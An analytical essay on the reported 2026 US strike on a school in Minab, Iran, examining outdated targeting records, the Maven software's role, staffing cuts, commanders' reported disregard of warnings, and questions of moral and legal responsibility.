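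Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, and the blast left many bodies unrecognisable. The government also made the death toll a political symbol, and Iran's football team wore "#168" pins when it arrived at the World Cup. Some early official figures don't add up. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites an Iranian judiciary announcement that at least 110 schoolchildren died, 66 boys and 54 girls, but those two figures total 120. Airwars' count is probably the most reliable, because other researchers can check it name by name.

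### How the school stayed on the target list

The most detailed account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which cites officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an article in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. US databases still listed the site as military in 2026.

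One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database. An American official similarly told AP that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery never reached the people who prepare targets. The two outlets may have relied on the same sources. According to The Decoder, when Bloomberg asked about the database's flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency did not address them directly and instead referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

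CNN's sources made a more serious allegation in July. They said senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources told Cohen that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The Pentagon has not confirmed this. If it is true, commanders who could have delayed the strikes knew beforehand that the intelligence might be wrong.

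There were also few specialists left to catch the error. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that the Biden administration had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left fewer than 20, and that the team at CENTCOM shrank from ten to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told AP that the cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists. But he also said that people in the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date when he worked there, so the cuts didn't create the problem.

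The order for a large opening assault came in the last days of February, and staff had far less time than in past conflicts to finalise the first day's 1,000 or more targets. They used Maven to build and vet lists of proposed targets in minutes, work that had previously taken hours.

### What the review reportedly says about AI

Bloomberg's sources listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as one of the targets for the first day. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence on the site, but it didn't. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

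Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added a function to Maven for rechecking the intelligence behind a target.

In March, Semafor reported that people, not AI, were to blame. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said analysts had missed both small changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Klare cites officials who told the New York Times that month that the cause was probably "human error in wartime", not new technology.

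These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. In all of them, the original mistake was an old record that people had failed to correct. Bloomberg's sources add that some staff may have stopped looking for such mistakes because they thought Maven would find them, but relying too much on software would also be a human error. Bloomberg's sources were probably better placed to know than Semafor's, since they took part in the review and spoke six months later. But they were anonymous too, and nobody outside the government can check their account against the review.

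A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version in April. CENTCOM has held it since then. An American official told CNN that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved many layers. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would stay unpublished until at least after the elections on November 3. It was still unpublished on October 23 and does not appear to have been released since.

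### Causes and circumstances

A failure helped cause the strike on the school if the strike probably wouldn't have happened without it. Other failures may have been present that morning without making a difference. Outsiders can only roughly tell the two kinds apart while the review is secret.

The outdated record was almost certainly a cause, because American planners would have had no reason to attack a building they knew was a school. The 2019 note's absence from the main database was probably a cause too, since a correction there should have taken the site off the list. Bypassing the warnings was a cause if heeding them would have led someone to look at a new image before the attack.

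The effect of the staffing cuts is harder to judge. Ten specialists at CENTCOM would have had 100 first-day targets each, and nobody knows whether they would have reached this one in time. They might have looked at it early because a building next to the base resembled a school, but only if they had seen a recent picture of the site.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the bad intelligence but turned it into decisions faster, with fewer chances to verify it. This seems right about the campaign as a whole but is less certain for this school, because the site was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and a slower campaign without AI could have struck it too. Over-reliance on Maven was a cause only if the staff would otherwise have checked the age of the record,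 which the public accounts don't establish.

### What each safeguard would have changed

| Safeguard | Would it have saved the school? |
|---|---|
| More accurate image recognition | Only if someone had run it on a recent picture of the site |
| Tests of a model's goals | No, since nothing suggests that a model steered the attack towards the school |
| Narrower scope for the software | Yes, if the limit had kept sites with old records off the list; a ban on controlling weapons would have changed nothing |
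| More time for review | Only if reviewers had used the time to find new evidence |
| Monitoring of operators | Possibly, if exercises had shown staff that Maven did not flag old records |
| Fresh data | Almost certainly |

More reviewers would have helped little if they had consulted the same record. Fresh data would have helped most, but no agency can keep thousands of entries current all the time, so the practical alternative is to enforce an expiry date on each one.

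If CNN's sources are right, the databases already had a weak version of this safeguard, a warning that commanders could ignore. Requiring commanders to sign for each target and give a reason before overriding an expiry date wouldn't stop a determined commander from doing it 1,000 times, but it would leave a record of who did.

Comparing old and new images of each target would have taken little time. At ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one day's work for 21 people. Most fixed targets had been on file for years, so staff could have done much of this before the order to attack.

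The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want software to check target lists against public maps such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. An enemy could exploit this by labelling its bases as schools, so a school label should prompt a closer look, not automatically remove the site from the target list. In Minab, a closer look would have shown the playground.

### Whether AI leaves nobody responsible

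Here, people are responsible for a harm if it is fair to blame them for it. This usually requires that they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. People are accountable if they have to explain their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A general may be responsible for a wrong strike but never have to account for it, and a junior officer may be punished for the general's mistake.

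In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does, but if it learns its behaviour from experience, neither of them may be able to predict or control it. Robert Sparrow applied this idea to autonomous weapons in 2007:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths.
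2. It is unfair to blame the programmers for choices they could not predict, especially if they warned the buyer about this.
3. It is unfair to blame the commander for choices that the machine made and the commander could not control.
4. Punishing a machine makes no sense.
5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Minab is a poor example of such a gap. The error was in a record that a person could read and correct, and one analyst had reportedly noticed it. People could also have waited for a new image. A 1990s database program with the same entry would have produced the same recommendation. Nobody has reported that a learning system behaved in a way its makers or users couldn't have predicted.

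A defender of the argument could reply that nobody had both the knowledge and the control. The analyst knew about the school but couldn't stop the strike, and the officer who approved it may not have known. This problem is real, but it comes from how organisations divide work. In 1999, long before modern AI, staff using outdated maps and databases mistakenly chose the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, so it evidently thought some people were responsible.

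A true gap in responsibility could still arise in another case. Suppose the software picks out a building because of a pattern that nobody can explain. The records are current, the software has done well in realistic tests, and an officer with plenty of time checks the target against independent evidence. The force strikes the building, which turns out to be a clinic. There may be nobody to blame, but the same is true when a careful human analyst makes an honest mistake. The force would still owe the victims an explanation and compensation.

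The more practical problem at Minab was an unassigned task. Some staff thought Maven would catch old intelligence, but its maker says this was not its function. If nobody had told staff who had to check the age of a record, the people who should have assigned the task are responsible for that failure.

### The operator, the institution and the supplier

The person who approved the target is the easiest to blame, because that approval came closest to the deaths. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a human operator can protect the system and those who built it by absorbing the blame for a failure. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, although a light on their panel had misled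 them about whether a valve had closed.

An officer who was under orders to approve many targets that day and opened a file wrongly describing the school as military would be in a similar position. Punishing only this officer would be unfair and would leave the old records in place. But some individuals may still deserve blame. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings bear more responsibility than the officer, because they weren't misled by a faulty display and had more information and power.

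Blaming the software could protect commanders in the same way. Crootof warns against this and instead blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, which she says the Pentagon already has the tools to improve. She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. As the rate of civilian harm in special operations fell, more missions succeeded. An institution can act on such findings by changing its databases, staffing and rules, which no single officer can do.

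Hegseth ordered the cuts to civilian-harm staff, and someone decided how many targets to strike on the first day. Individuals made these decisions, even though an institution carried them out, and blaming only "the institution" risks implying that nobody in particular did anything wrong. It seems best to hold the institution responsible for repairing the process and compensating victims, and individuals responsible for risks they knowingly took.

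Palantir's defence is fair about the data, since a government agency maintains the database. It is less convincing about the recommendation, because Maven put the site forward. How much blame Palantir deserves depends on its contract, what it told users about the software, and whether the Pentagon had asked for a check on old intelligence. The new function shows that such a check could be built within months, so the Pentagon could probably have had one before the war if either side had made it a priority. Adding it isn't an admission of fault, and American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs.

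Even if Palantir were partly at fault, it might never have to pay. Crootof notes that military contractors are protected from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. That protection weakens suppliers' incentive to look for dangerous faults, though they still want to win the next contract.

### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Criminal responsibility depends heavily on what people knew. Someone acts with intent if they attack a school knowing that it is one. They are reckless if they know there is a serious risk that a building is civilian and attack anyway, and negligent if they don't know about the risk but should.

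No published evidence suggests that an American officer knew the building was a school and meant to hit it. Staff who assumed that Maven would flag old records were probably negligent at most. Commanders who read a warning that their intelligence was severely out of date and ignored it to save time would be much closer to reckless.

A commander's responsibility depends partly on how specific the warning was. Suppose a commander learns only that 300 records on a target list are old, and that each has a 2% chance of now being a civilian site. The risk for any one target seems low, but the commander should expect about six civilian sites on the list, and there is a 99.8% chance of at least one. Legal tests mostly apply to one attack at a time, so it is unclear whether approving the whole list would count as reckless. Morally, it is hard to see why not knowing which sites are civilian should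 excuse the commander.

Courts have not settled whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. In the 2003 Galić case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, but not negligently. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court. American military law has lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty, that can cover negligence. After the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody.

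The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. Crust News reported that the mission said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". Amnesty International argued more cautiously that the attack would be reckless if the attackers had not taken adequate precautions.

*The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) disputes the mission's reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. One difficulty is that the mission, as AP quotes it, called the attack "indiscriminate" while finding that the missiles were aimed at the school. An indiscriminate attack is usually one that isn't, or can't be, aimed at a particular military target. A precise strike on a building that the attacker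 wrongly believes to be military doesn't fit this description well, unless the attacker had almost no basis for that belief.

A country can break the laws of war even if none of its officers is guilty of a crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the reported findings show a violation that can't be reduced to "a blameless mistake". The duty to verify targets applies to the armed force as a whole, so the analyst's note being in the wrong system is no defence.

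If the attackers took all feasible precautions, the law gives the victims very little. Crootof accepts that people who don't act wilfully shouldn't face criminal punishment for accidents in war, but wants separate mechanisms to compensate victims and recognise what happened to them. These would also give armed forces a reason to prevent accidents. That incentive might be weak if the money came from the general budget and no commander felt the loss, so payments should probably come with a public explanation of what went wrong.

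### What an investigator would need

Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the quick legal clarity people want after civilians die. Most questions about Minab concern what particular people knew before the attack, and the answers are mainly in American files.

An investigator should first establish who last renewed the database entry, when, and on the basis of which image. The 2019 note would show whether the analyst sent the discovery to anyone and who had access to it. Records of the warnings should show which commanders saw them, whether they named this site, and who decided to go ahead. If the warnings covered thousands of sites in general terms, the case for recklessness is weaker than if one appeared in the school's own file.

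To judge Maven's role in the strike, an investigator would need the version in use that day, the data it received about the site, and a copy of what it displayed to each user. Without that copy, the investigator couldn't tell whether Maven left out the age of the record or users overlooked it. Training materials and the Pentagon's contract with Palantir could settle whether staff had any reason to expect a warning about old records. The logs should also show whether a language model summarised the file and left out the date.

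The approval records should include the time each person spent on the file, any legal advice, and any objections. Orders from above matter just as much, particularly any that set a number of targets for the first day. An investigator who saw only the approving officer's log might blame that officer for a pace that someone else had set.

After a notable strike, analysts normally review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence in the third stage of a battle damage assessment. CNN's sources said in July that nobody had ordered this stage for Minab, and they called the omission unprecedented. One of them believed that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such a review contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and Hegseth was angry with the agency that produced it. Another official told CNN that the independent investigation had replaced the review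 and that the two couldn't run at the same time.

CENTCOM chose the targets, commissioned the investigation and now controls when its findings come out. According to CNN's sources, it also gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with people involved in the strike, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. An investigator from outside CENTCOM therefore needs copies of the records that CENTCOM can't alter or withhold, and the power to publish an unclassified account. After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what happened in less than a month.
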